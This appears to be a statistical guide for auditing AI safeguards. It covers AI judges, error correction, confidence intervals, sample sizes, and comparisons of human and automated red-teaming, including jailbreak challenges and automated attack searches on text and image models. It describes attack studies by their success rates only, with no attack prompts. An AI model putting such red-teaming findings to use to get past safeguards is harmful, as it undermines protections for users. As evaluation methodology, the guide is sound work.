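Simple percentage agreement is misleading when failures are rare. Suppose two coders each mark 10 of 100 responses as failures, but only five are the same responses. They agree on 90 of the 100, which sounds good. But two coders who each marked 10% at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

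kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two people labelled 400 generated images as safe or unsafe, with a kappa of 0.786.

An AI judge can also agree with people on most items and still miss most failures. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) tested an automatic judge that looked for particular values expressed in images. It matched the human majority on 77.5% of 240 items but found only 19 of the 73 that people had marked as expressing the value in question. An auditor should therefore report how many of the failures identified by people a judge also finds, along with overall agreement.

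### AI judges

AI judges can process thousands of responses cheaply, but their quality varies widely. On the 400 images in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, three automatic classifiers agreed with the human labels 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2% of the time. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges on 596 text responses that people had labelled. A classifier built for the task found 97% of the harmful responses, while three general-purpose models found between 6% and 65%. The classifier also flagged some harmless responses, so it would have reported about 17% more failures than the human coders did, while the weakest general-purpose model would have reported less than a tenth as many.

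*A Coin Flip for Safety* concludes that AI judges do little better than chance on responses to adversarial prompts. This is too pessimistic for most audits, because people in that study labelled only responses that another AI judge had already flagged, which left out the obvious refusals that any judge would get right. The results do show that AI judges are unreliable on difficult cases and that several judges can agree on a wrong label.

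Auditors can use multiple judges to find the cases that need human attention. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) used the votes of three AI judges to sort items into five levels, from clearly safe to clearly unsafe. An auditor could send human coders every disputed response, along with a random sample of the unanimous ones to catch mistakes that all the judges made.

### Ten judgments per image

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which an AI grader decided which images were forbidden. OpenAI used prompts designed to produce forbidden images, and the grader judged each image ten times. An image counted as forbidden if the consensus was that it broke OpenAI's policy. OpenAI then checked whether its prompt filter or image filter would have caught it.

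| Result | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Judged forbidden | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image filter | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt filter | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by either filter | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

The percentages in the last four rows are shares of the forbidden images. Both filters look weaker in thinking mode, but the overall failure rate was almost the same, at 0.9% of all images in instant mode and 0.8% in thinking mode. OpenAI trained thinking mode to turn forbidden requests into harmless pictures, so it produced far fewer images for the filters to catch. The remaining forbidden images may also have been harder to detect.

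Judging an image ten times reduces random errors, but it doesn't help if the grader misunderstands the policy or consistently overlooks something. In Fogliato and colleagues' deception audit, the failure rate stayed between 17% and 19% when one judge scored the same 120 conversations five more times, but other judges gave rates from 5% to 20%.

The system card doesn't state how many of the ten judgments make a consensus, or how often the grader's judgments matched people's. Even a small error rate would matter. In instant mode, the grader labeled 2,427 images harmless. If 2% of those were actually forbidden and the filters missed them too, the failure rate would be 2.4% instead of 0.9%.

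### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that the judge marks as failures. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly marks as failures. The observed failure rate is then

observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate).

Rearranging this gives the correction:

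true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Suppose a judge with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1 flags 30% of responses as failures. The corrected failure rate is (0.30 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 25%. Among 1,000 responses, the judge would correctly flag 225 of the 250 real failures and wrongly flag 75 of the 750 acceptable responses, for a total of 300.

| True failure rate | Rate this judge reports |
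|---|---|
| 1% | 10.8% |
| 25% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 74% |

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains that an imperfect judge overstates low failure rates and understates high ones. The distortion is worst for good safeguards. If a safeguard's true failure rate is 1% and the judge wrongly flags 10% of acceptable responses, more than nine in ten of the reported failures would be false alarms.

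### Why each tool needs its own check

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each have a true failure rate of 50%. A judge is 80% accurate on both, but it reports failure rates of 46% for the first and 60% for the second. Those figures imply that the judge catches 76% of real failures on the first system and wrongly flags 16% of acceptable responses, compared with 90% and 30% on the second. More of its mistakes on the second system are therefore false alarms.

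Correcting each system's result with the judge's error rates for that system gives 50% for both. Correcting both results with the judge's average error rates across the two systems gives 38% and 62%. This widens the false gap from 14 points to 23, so a shared correction can be worse than none. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case in real data where a shared correction ranked the worse of two language models first with high confidence.

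Fiedler also warns against trusting any correction when TPR − FPR is small, because the formula divides by that difference. A one-point error in the observed rate becomes 1.25 points after correction if the difference is 0.8, and five points if it is 0.2.

Fogliato and colleagues had three language models judge conversations with those same three models. These failure rates are calculated from the shares of conversations that complied with the deception rules.

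| Audited model | Judged by GPT-5.5 | Judged by Opus 4.7 | Judged by Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18% | 20% | 5% |
| Opus 4.7 | 36% | 3% | 1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 50% | 33% | 3% |

GPT-5.5 had the lowest failure rate of the three when it judged itself and the highest when Grok 4.3 was the judge. Opus 4.7 also ranked itself first, but Grok 4.3 did not. The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a company whose tools are not in the audit.

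An auditor of image or voice tools should expect similar differences. A judge might mistake one tool's glossy images for harmless illustrations, or another tool's noisy recordings might be harder to compare with the real speaker's voice. Human coders should therefore check a random sample of responses from every tool, and from every version if the audit compares versions.

### False alarms in repeated requests

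When a prompt counts as a failure if any one of its K requests fails, the judge's false alarms add up just as real failures do. If a tool never fails but the judge has a false positive rate of 5%, about 64% of prompts will seem to fail at least once in 20 requests. The share will be lower if the judge repeats its mistakes on similar pictures.

Fogliato and colleagues point out that false alarms also add up within a single response when breaking any one of several rules counts as a failure. With ten rules and a 1% chance of a false alarm on each, a judge would wrongly fail about 10% of acceptable responses.

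*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested attack methods, including one that makes up to 10,000 attempts per prompt. In one comparison, this method had the highest success rate according to an AI judge, but the lowest after the researchers allowed for the judge's false alarms.

The best remedy is to have people check every response the judge flags, as White Circle did in its test of image generators. This is practical when a tool rarely fails. Checking only flagged responses doesn't find the failures the judge missed, so people also need to check a random sample of the responses it passed.

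### What the human check adds to the standard error

An auditor learns a judge's TPR and FPR from a limited number of human-coded responses, so these are estimates too. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the standard error of the corrected rate that includes this uncertainty:

√[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + r² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR).

Here p is the observed rate, r is the corrected rate and n is the number of responses that only the judge scored. To check the judge, people coded m₀ acceptable responses and m₁ failures.

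Suppose the judge scores 1,000 responses and labels 30% of them failures. People and the judge also both code another 200 responses, chosen at random from the same audit. Of these, 150 are acceptable and 50 are failures. With the same TPR of 0.9 and FPR of 0.1, the standard errors are as follows.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's rate, uncorrected | 30% | 1.4 points |
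| Corrected, as if TPR and FPR were known exactly | 25% | 1.8 points |
| Corrected, with TPR and FPR estimated from the 200 | 25% | 3.2 points |
| Human codes for the 200 alone | 25% | 3.1 points |

The uncorrected rate has the smallest standard error but is wrong by five points. Increasing the number of responses from 1,000 to 10,000 would only reduce the corrected rate's standard error from 3.2 to 2.7 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human check. In this example, the AI judge doesn't improve the estimate, since the 200 human codes alone give a slightly more precise one.

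A newer method, called prediction-powered inference, makes better use of the judge. It starts with the human-coded rate and adjusts it by comparing how often the judge flags the 200 human-coded responses with how often it flags the rest. Suppose people find failures in 27% of the 200, while the judge flags 33% of those 200 but only 30% of the other 1,000. The 200 probably contain slightly too many failures by chance, so the method lowers the estimate to about 25%. The size of the adjustment depends on how closely the judge's decisions follow the human ones. In this example the standard error would be about 2.2 points, clearly smaller than with either the formula or the human codes alone. Lee and colleagues show that this method can be biased if the human-coded responses are a different mix from the rest, so auditors should choose them at random.

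## How large is the standard error?

The standard error depends more on the number of prompts than on the number of requests. An audit that sends 40 prompts ten times each can easily have a standard error of 4 percentage points, twice what the usual formula gives for 400 requests. Requests that share a prompt tend to have the same result, so each repeat adds less information than a new prompt would. Requests that share an account or a test day can have the same problem. The usual formula is also unreliable when an audit finds no failures, because it then gives a standard error of zero.

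### The usual formula

If an auditor sends N independent requests and a share p of them fail, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/N).

For 400 requests and a 20% failure rate, this gives 2.0 points, and a 95% interval of about 16% to 24%.

The formula is correct if the auditor draws a new prompt at random for every request. If the auditor sends 40 prompts ten times each, the requests are not independent. Another auditor with 40 different prompts might get quite a different rate, and sending the first 40 prompts more often wouldn't reveal this.

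Miller addressed this problem for language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, when most published test scores had no margin of error. The paper treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen set. The error in the average score then comes partly from which questions were drawn and partly from chance in the answers.

### Variance between prompts and within them

The two parts are easiest to combine as variances, because the variances of unrelated errors add. A variance is the square of a standard deviation.

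Suppose prompt i has its own chance of failure, pᵢ. These chances differ between prompts, and B is their variance. If the auditor sends the prompt m times, the share of failures will differ from pᵢ by chance, with a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/m. Let W be the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over all prompts. The observed failure rate of a randomly drawn prompt then has a variance of B + W/m. Averaging over n independent prompts divides this by n, so

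variance of the failure rate = B/n + W/(nm),

and the standard error is its square root.

In the example of 40 prompts and ten requests each, suppose the average failure rate is 20%, B is 0.06 and W is 0.10. The variance is 0.06/40 + 0.10/400, or 0.00175, and the standard error is 4.2 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 12% to 28%. The 400 requests give only as much precision as about 91 independent requests would.

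B and W always add up to p(1 − p), here 0.16, so the new formula gives the same result as the usual one when each prompt is sent only once. It also gives the same result when every prompt has the same chance of failure, as in the even tool described earlier, because B is then zero. With 40 prompts sent ten times each, the standard error would be 1.1 percentage points for the even tool and 2.5 for the uneven tool, although both have a 5% failure rate.

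An auditor can calculate the standard error without knowing B or W, by finding each prompt's failure rate, taking the standard deviation of those 40 rates, and dividing it by √40. That standard deviation already includes both kinds of variation.

### These prompts, or prompts like them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a system's accuracy on one fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. Accuracy on the fixed set has a smaller standard error because the choice of questions adds no uncertainty.

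For the 40 prompts in the example, only the W part remains, so the standard error is √(0.10/400), or 1.6 points. This is correct for those exact prompts, while the 4.2 points is correct for prompts like them. The usual formula gives 2.0 points, which is too high for the first case and too low for the second.

The smaller standard error is appropriate when rerunning the same prompts to see whether the tool has changed. A headline claim such as "the tool fails on 20% of requests for fake political pictures" requires the larger one. NIST points out that two models can differ significantly on a fixed set of questions but not on the wider set.

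### More prompts or more repeats

| Prompts | Requests per prompt | Total requests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 4.2 points |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 4.0 points |
| 40 | 1,000 | 40,000 | 3.9 points |
| 80 | 5 | 400 | 3.2 points |
| 80 | 10 | 800 | 3.0 points |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.0 points |

With 40 prompts, no number of repeats can bring the standard error below 3.9 points. Doubling the number of prompts reduces the standard error far more than doubling the repeats. For a total of 400 requests, sending 400 prompts once each gives the most precise average.

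But that last design can't measure an at-least-one-in-K rate, which requires repeats. Sending each prompt ten times measures the at-least-one-in-10 rate, but each prompt then gives only one yes-or-no result. If half of 40 prompts fail at least once, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/40), or 7.9 percentage points. An auditor who wants both rates needs many prompts and many repeats.

For the average rate alone, the best number of repeats depends on cost. It is roughly

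m = √((W/B) × (cost of a new prompt / cost of a request)).

If writing and checking a prompt costs as much as ten requests, including the judging, the example gives about four requests per prompt.

Miller advises auditors who use an API against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. At a lower temperature, a prompt that would otherwise fail 60% of the time may fail every time, and one that would fail 40% of the time may never fail. The variation within prompts disappears, but the variation between them grows, and in one of Miller's examples it triples. The auditor would also be testing a setting that the public may not use.

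### Accounts, days and related prompts

Results can also cluster by account. If each account sends M requests and the correlation between two results from the same account is ρ, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (M − 1)ρ. Even a weak correlation matters when each account sends many requests. If ρ is 0.05 and four accounts send 100 requests each, the factor is 5.95, and a standard error of 2.0 points becomes 4.9. If 40 accounts send ten requests each instead, the standard error rises only to 2.4.

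Prompts that are variations on one goal have the same problem. Ten rewordings of a request for the same fake arrest photo are not independent, so the auditor should group them by goal. The specimen registration groups all requests about one mayor for this reason.

Cluster-robust standard errors allow for any pattern of similarity within a group, as long as the groups are independent of each other. To calculate one, the auditor subtracts the overall failure rate from each result, adds up these differences within each group, squares each group's total, and adds up the squares. The auditor then takes the square root of that sum and divides it by the number of requests. If results in a group tend to fall on the same side of the average, their differences accumulate and the standard error grows. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error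 three times as large as the usual one.

Each request belongs to both a prompt and an account, so the auditor can use two-way clustering, which MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) describe in *Cluster-Robust Inference*. The auditor adds the variance with requests grouped by prompt to the variance with requests grouped by account, then subtracts the variance with requests grouped by the combination of the two, because the first two both include it. In the example with 40 prompts and 40 accounts, if no account sends the same prompt twice, the variance is 0.00175 + 0.00058 − 0.00040 = 0.00193. The standard error is therefore 4.4 points, slightly more than when requests are grouped by prompt alone.

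Days can be a third kind of group. An audit that runs on one day has only one such group, so no formula can estimate how much the failure rate varies from day to day. The auditor can spread the requests over several weeks or limit the conclusion to that day.

Some groupings do not need this adjustment. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) grouped the problems in a mathematics test by subject and difficulty. The groups seemed to cause strong clustering, but the effect disappeared when every sample had the same mix of groups. In an audit, subjects that the auditor chose deliberately and would use again, such as vaping and tanning in the public health study, are a fixed part of the design. They would count as clusters only if the auditor had drawn them from a longer list.

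### Too few groups

Cluster-robust standard errors need a reasonable number of groups. Qiu tested this by repeatedly drawing 100 mathematics problems from a large collection in which many problems were variants of one template. A 95% interval should contain the true score in 95% of draws.

| Templates | Variants of each | Standard deviation of the score | Usual interval contains the true score | Bootstrap over templates contains it |
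|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 | 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 | 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The bootstrap in the last column resamples whole groups. In an audit, a program would draw 40 prompts at random from the original 40, allowing duplicates and keeping all ten responses to each, and then recalculate the failure rate. It would repeat both steps thousands of times. The standard deviation of the recalculated rates is the standard error. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average, but it is useful for more complicated measures, such as the chance of at least one failure in five requests, estimated from ten requests per prompt.

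The bootstrap has too little to resample when there are few groups. When Qiu drew 40 programming tasks from two software projects, the bootstrap intervals contained the true score 53% of the time, and when all the tasks came from one project, the intervals never contained it.

No particular number of groups is always enough. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that the standard errors are also unreliable when a few groups are much larger than the rest. They recommend a more elaborate method, the wild cluster bootstrap, as a routine check. A simpler precaution is to replace the usual multiplier of 1.96 with a larger one from the t distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of groups minus one.

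In the 2024 audit of politicians' voices, ElevenLabs had a failure rate of 35% over 40 runs. The usual standard error is 7.5 points, but it assumes the runs are independent. These runs used only eight voices, and the result was nearly always the same for all five scripts in a voice. Grouping the runs by voice gives a standard error of 17 points. With eight groups, the 95% confidence interval extends 2.36 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which gives a range from zero to 76%.

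An auditor with few groups can also estimate ρ from separate data. Qiu did this and widened the usual interval by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of problems per group. On the mathematics problems, the widened intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time. For the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, coverage fell to 76% with ten templates, so auditors should be cautious about using the correction for an at-least-one-in-K rate.

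### Multilevel models

A mixed model, also called a multilevel model, can estimate all these sources of variation together if it includes a separate baseline for each prompt, account and day. Encarnación and colleagues used a mixed model with a baseline for each prompt to compare ChatGPT's website and API.

Keller and colleagues applied mixed models to 22 language models on three benchmarks and got narrower intervals than with simpler methods. The mixed models also separate B, the variation between questions, from W, the variation between repeats of the same question. The language models averaged about 83% on both a set of questions about data tables and a set about logical fallacies. Compared with the fallacy questions, their results on the table questions varied less between repeats of the same question but more from one question to the next. This difference matters to an auditor choosing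 between more prompts and more repeats.

The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, and an auditor can easily misspecify the model. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* reports that its first attempt at specifying the model was faulty. For a single failure rate from a balanced design, the standard deviation of the prompt rates is easier to check.

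No method can account for variation that the auditor never sampled. Messing (2026) notes in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that standard confidence intervals leave out the effects of prompt wording, temperature and the choice of AI judge, and that the problem gets worse with more data. If an audit uses one wording per goal and one judge, extra requests narrow the interval even though another wording or judge might give a different rate.

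### Small samples and no failures

The usual interval is unreliable in small samples even when every request is independent. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, 95% intervals from 100 questions contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

[p + z²/(2N) ± z√(p(1 − p)/N + z²/(4N²))] / (1 + z²/N),

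with z = 1.96 for 95%. The table applies both formulas to results from NewsGuard's audit of voice assistants, which sent 20 prompts of each kind.

| Result | Failures | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Voice, malign prompts | 10 of 20 | 28% to 72% | 30% to 70% |
| ChatGPT Voice, innocent prompts | 1 of 20 | −5% to 15% | 1% to 24% |
| Alexa+, malign prompts | 0 of 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16% |

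The usual formula gives an impossible negative rate in the second row and false certainty in the third. Alexa+ did well, but 20 prompts are too few to rule out a failure rate of 10%.

When an audit finds no failures, the auditor can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate directly. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in 100 independent requests is (1 − p)^100. This falls to 5% when p is about 3%, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that. The limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of requests. The Wilson interval's upper end is slightly higher (3.7%) because it allows for error in both directions.

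Even with an upper limit of 3%, a failure can be likely over many requests. If the true rate were at that limit, the next 100 requests would have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. If the auditor starts by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely, as Bowyer and colleagues do in their Bayesian method, that chance is about 50%.

Repeated prompts weaken the evidence further. In the public health study, ChatGPT had no failures in 100 requests, but these were 50 prompts, each sent twice. The upper limit on the failure rate is 3% if all the requests were independent and 6% if the second request for each prompt added no information. The data can't show which limit is closer to correct, because every prompt had the same result both times.

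### The error in the 41%

CCDH published no margin of error for its 2024 finding that image tools failed in 41% of 160 runs. The usual formula gives a standard error of 3.9 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of 34% to 49%.

The 160 runs came from only 40 prompts, each tried on all four tools. If the tools tended to fail on the same prompts, the standard error is larger than it would be for 160 independent runs. But CCDH fixed the tools and split the prompts evenly between candidates and voting, which makes the error smaller. The published failure counts set limits on the combined effect. If each tool's failures were unrelated to the others' within each subject, the standard error is about 3.2 points. It is about 5.1 points if the failures overlapped as much as the counts allow, with the other three tools also failing on every voting prompt that DreamStudio failed on. The 95%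 interval could therefore be as narrow as 35–48% or as wide as 31–51%.

Even the wider interval covers only prompts that the same researchers might have written on these subjects, for these four tools.

Readers would need the result for every prompt on every tool to calculate a proper standard error. CCDH offers its full dataset on request, which may be enough. A more complete report would also include the result of every attempt, who made it, and how each of the three researchers judged the picture. Because CCDH kept only the best edited attempt, readers can't tell from its dataset how often a single edited prompt succeeded.

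### How many prompts an audit needs

Official guidance gives safeguard auditors little help with sample size. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from an international network of government AI testing bodies, advises evaluators to balance the number of test items and trials against their budget, but it excludes safeguard testing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced draft guidance in January 2026, is also limited to automated benchmarks. The variance formula nevertheless applies equally well to safeguard tests.

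Rearranging it gives the number of prompts needed for a chosen standard error:

n = (B + W/m) / (standard error)².

A 95% margin of about 5 points either way requires a standard error of 2.5 points. The results below use the same B and W as before.

| Requests per prompt | Prompts needed | Total requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 256 |
| 2 | 176 | 352 |
| 5 | 128 | 640 |
| 10 | 112 | 1,120 |

An audit with fewer than 96 prompts can't reach this precision however often it repeats them.

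Comparing two tools on the same prompts requires a different calculation, because the paired standard error depends on how the gap between the tools varies. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of size d at the 5% significance level, Miller's formula is

n = 7.85 × (D + W₁/m + W₂/m) / d².

D is the variance, across prompts, of the gap between the two tools' chances of failure, and W₁ and W₂ are the tools' within-prompt variances. If both tools resemble the one in the example and their chances of failure have a correlation of 0.5, D is 0.06. Detecting a 10-point gap with five requests per prompt to each tool would then take 79 prompts, or 790 requests in total. Detecting a 5-point gap would take four times as many. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point gap between two language models requires 969 questions.

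These calculations need estimates of B and W before the audit begins. A small trial can supply them if it repeats each prompt at least twice, but the estimates are unreliable if the trial uses too few questions. In Qiu's tests, trials based on six original questions gave estimates of the effect of clustering that ranged from 38% too low to 20% too high, while trials based on 15 were usually within about 15%. Qiu's trial also needed more requests than the test it was meant to plan, so a separate trial makes most sense for an auditor who will use its estimates several times. An auditor who plans to repeat an audit can use the first round to choose the sample size for the second.

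## Do human and automated testers find the same failure rate?

Human and automated testers often find different failure rates, and which of them finds more failures depends on how a study counts. In a large collection of security puzzles, people who automated their requests succeeded more often than people who wrote each one by hand. In a contest on shared tasks, the human participants as a group beat an automated search, but the search beat two of the three people who tried every task. Both studies tested text models. There is little direct evidence on image tools, and there seems to be even less on voice tools, so an auditor who has used only one kind of tester shouldn't assume that the other would find the same rate.

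### Users who chose to automate

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 requests that 1,674 users sent to 30 challenges on Crucible, a public site for practising attacks on AI models. Each challenge set a goal that a text model's safeguards were meant to prevent. Only 1.97% of individual requests succeeded over 400 days. But users typically tried a challenge many times, and they eventually solved it in 48.79% of cases, counting all of one user's attempts at one challenge as a single case.

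Users solved 69.5% of the pairs in which they automated at least some requests and 47.6% of the others. The table adds figures calculated from the published results.

| Approach | Pairs | Solved | Requests per pair | Requests per solved pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual only | About 6,280 | 47.6% | 8 | 17 |
| Some automation | 347 | 69.5% | 473 | 680 |

(Mulla and colleagues describe the averages of 8 and 473 requests as per session, but they match the total of 214,271 only as averages per pair.)

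Automation therefore did better per person but much worse per request. The 69.5% is the relevant figure for a company worried about a patient attacker with a program, but the last column matters more if a tool bans accounts after a few forbidden requests.

Users decided whether to automate, and those who did were probably better programmers and more determined, so the 22-point gap doesn't show that automation caused the extra successes. Suppose 1,000 people start a challenge by hand. Of these, 400 solve it within minutes, 500 give up, and 100 write a program, which solves it for 60 of them. The manual success rate is 44% (400 of 900) and the automated rate is 60%. But if the same 60 would have solved it by hand with equal effort, the program made no difference.

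The labelling method adds to this problem. The researchers inferred from users' behaviour whether they had automated their requests, and did not ask them. They began by labelling sessions of more than 1,000 requests as automated and those of ten or fewer as manual, then used a classifier and language models for the less obvious cases. Someone who gave up after three requests therefore counted as a manual failure almost by definition.

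Mulla and colleagues also point out that automation tends to appear on harder challenges, because people rarely write a program for a challenge they can solve by hand in five minutes. This could have hidden some of automation's advantage, but it seems to have had little effect on the overall gap, since the average manual success rate is still about 48% when challenges are weighted by how often people automated them. Selection in who chose to automate is a much more serious problem.

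### A contest on shared tasks

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) compared people with an automated search on the same 29 scenarios. Each scenario combined a text model, a task and, in most cases, an added safeguard. The people had entered an online competition with cash prizes and more than 500 participants. The search program repeatedly revised its prompts based on the results, making up to 800 requests per scenario.

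| Tester | Scenarios in which the tester succeeded |
|---|---|
| All participants, pooled | 100% |
| Best individual who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search, one run | 69% |
| The other two individuals who tried all 29 | Below 69% |

The pooled figure counts a scenario as a success if any participant succeeded. Up to 500 people tried each scenario, so even very weak testers would do well as a group. If each of 500 people had a 1% chance of succeeding, at least one would succeed about 99% of the time.

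The search ran only once per scenario, and Nasr and colleagues expect it would have done much better with several runs, because its results varied a lot between runs. A second run could have raised its success rate to about 90% if it had a 69% chance of success on every scenario, but the rate would have stayed at 69% if it always failed on the same nine scenarios.

The comparison with individuals is closer, but it includes only three people. The best of them beat the search by about two scenarios. Nasr and colleagues caution that participants put different amounts of effort into different scenarios, whereas boredom and prize preferences don't affect a program. They also warn against using the average participant as the human benchmark. Entrants ranged from experts to beginners, and some may have submitted many poor attempts, so the average could understate how well a competent tester performs.

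The human and automated testers had slightly different objectives. The competition rewarded short prompts, so a participant who had already succeeded had a reason to keep shortening the prompt, while the automated search only had to succeed.

### Why the winner changes

Mulla and colleagues counted each person separately, while the contest's 100% figure pools everyone's results. Pooling the Crucible results in the same way nearly removes automation's advantage. Together, users solved 29 of the 30 challenges with some automation and 28 by hand, and only about 20 people in total had tried the other two by hand. In the contest, counting each person separately makes automation look better, because the automated search did better than two out of three people.

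The number of attempts allowed also differed. Crucible users could send unlimited requests, and one sent 37,698. The search in the contest had a fixed limit, but the participants as a group could make far more attempts than any one person.

The tasks also differed. In many Crucible challenges, users had to extract hidden information from a chatbot, while contestants had to make an AI assistant take an unwanted action. Automation may suit some tasks better than others. Even within Crucible, the success rate with automation was lower than the manual rate on several challenges, though few people had automated those.

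Automated testers have also improved since 2025. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. It found more working attacks than human testers had on scenarios from a late-2025 challenge. An outside auditor's program might not beat people, because OpenAI trained this model against its own models on a very large scale, which no outside auditor could do.

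### What is known about image and voice tools

Early public testing of image tools relied on people. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition in which 214 participants tried about 12,000 different prompts on DALL·E 2 and several versions of Stable Diffusion. Of these, 88 participants submitted images that they considered harmful. The competition had no automated testers, so it can't show whether a program would have found more.

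In *From Seed to Harvest*, Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) later took 1,000 of those human prompts and had language models write new ones, so that they could compare human and machine writing. They guided the models with a human prompt as an example, a description of a human strategy, or both, and compared the three approaches. Three automatic classifiers then judged the images.

| Source of prompts | Nudity classifier | Stable Diffusion's own filter | General classifier |
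|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 15% | 18% |
| Machine, with a human example | 40% | 3% | 17% |
| Machine, with a human strategy | 51% | 2% | 12% |
| Machine, with both | 31% | 36% | 12% |

Prompts written from a strategy alone had the highest failure rate according to the first classifier and the lowest according to the second, so the ranking of methods depends on the classifier. The human testers' rate isn't comparable with the others under either classifier, because it includes only images that participants had already picked out as harmful and leaves out their unsuccessful attempts. For the combined method, the researchers counted every image from every prompt, including harmless images that lowered its rate.

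The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers the image generator OpenAI released that March. Outside testers had thousands of conversations in which they tried to get forbidden images. OpenAI replayed these conversations automatically and compared the results with those from thousands of conversations that a program had written. It also tested prompts based on real-world use.

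| Source of prompts | Failures with filters only | Failures with filters and model refusals | Allowed requests refused, with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 14.4% |
| Automated testers | 3.1% | 2.5% | 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.7% |

OpenAI considered the human and automated results similar. With every safeguard on, they differ by 0.4 percentage points. If each set had contained 2,000 independent conversations, the standard error of that gap would be about 0.5 points, so chance could easily explain it. The gap is wider with filters alone, which might mean the model's refusals stopped some of the human testers' better attempts.

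These figures compare two collections of prompts rather than two kinds of tester. A person would respond to a refusal by trying something else, which a replayed conversation can't do. The two sets may also have covered different goals in different proportions. With every safeguard on, the safeguards failed more than twice as often on the real-world prompts as on either adversarial set, so the mix of requests can matter more than who wrote them.

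Human and automated test sets are not always independent. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write more prompts like those from human testers, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). If both sets then produce the same failure rate, the rates may match only because GPT-4 imitated the human prompts well. More recently, OpenAI reported an automated test for Images 2.5 but no comparison with human testers.

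Comparisons on voice tools seem to be even rarer. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes early testing of a model that could listen and speak, with ten people in the first phase and 30 in the second, but the number of testers doesn't show what failure rate a program would have found. The text results may not apply to speech, because a person can change tone or interrupt, and a program that speaks in a synthetic voice may get a different response even with the same words. An auditor could separate these effects by having the program play recordings of human speakers as well as synthetic speech.

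### A fairer comparison

To find out what automation adds, an auditor can randomly assign recruits to test by hand or with a program. Each person's results should count toward their assigned group, even if they give up or switch methods. Otherwise the most determined people could end up mostly in one group, as they probably did on Crucible.

To compare people with a program that works alone, the auditor can give both the same goals on the same tool. The auditor assigns each goal to a randomly chosen person and to a fresh run of the program, with the same type of account and during the same days. The judges, whether people or AI models, should not know whether a person or the program sent the request. Both testers also need the same information, such as the filter's confidence score that the automated search received after each attempt in some of Nasr and colleagues' tests. That score helps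 a tester see whether an attempt came close.

Equal budgets are harder to define because human and automated testing use different resources. Suppose a person costs $140 an hour and sends 20 requests an hour, each with a 2% chance of success. A program sends 1,000 requests an hour, each with a 0.2% chance of success. Every request costs 50 cents, including judging.

| Budget for one goal | Person reaches the goal | Program reaches the goal |
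|---|---|---|
| 20 requests | 33% | 4% |
| $150 | 33% | 45% |
| One hour | 33% | 86% |

All three comparisons are fair in some sense, but the human tester does better only in the first. The auditor should therefore plot the share of goals reached twice, once against the number of requests and once against hours, including the time spent writing and repairing the program. If the program's accounts are blocked because of its speed, the auditor should keep those blocks in the results, like any other ban.

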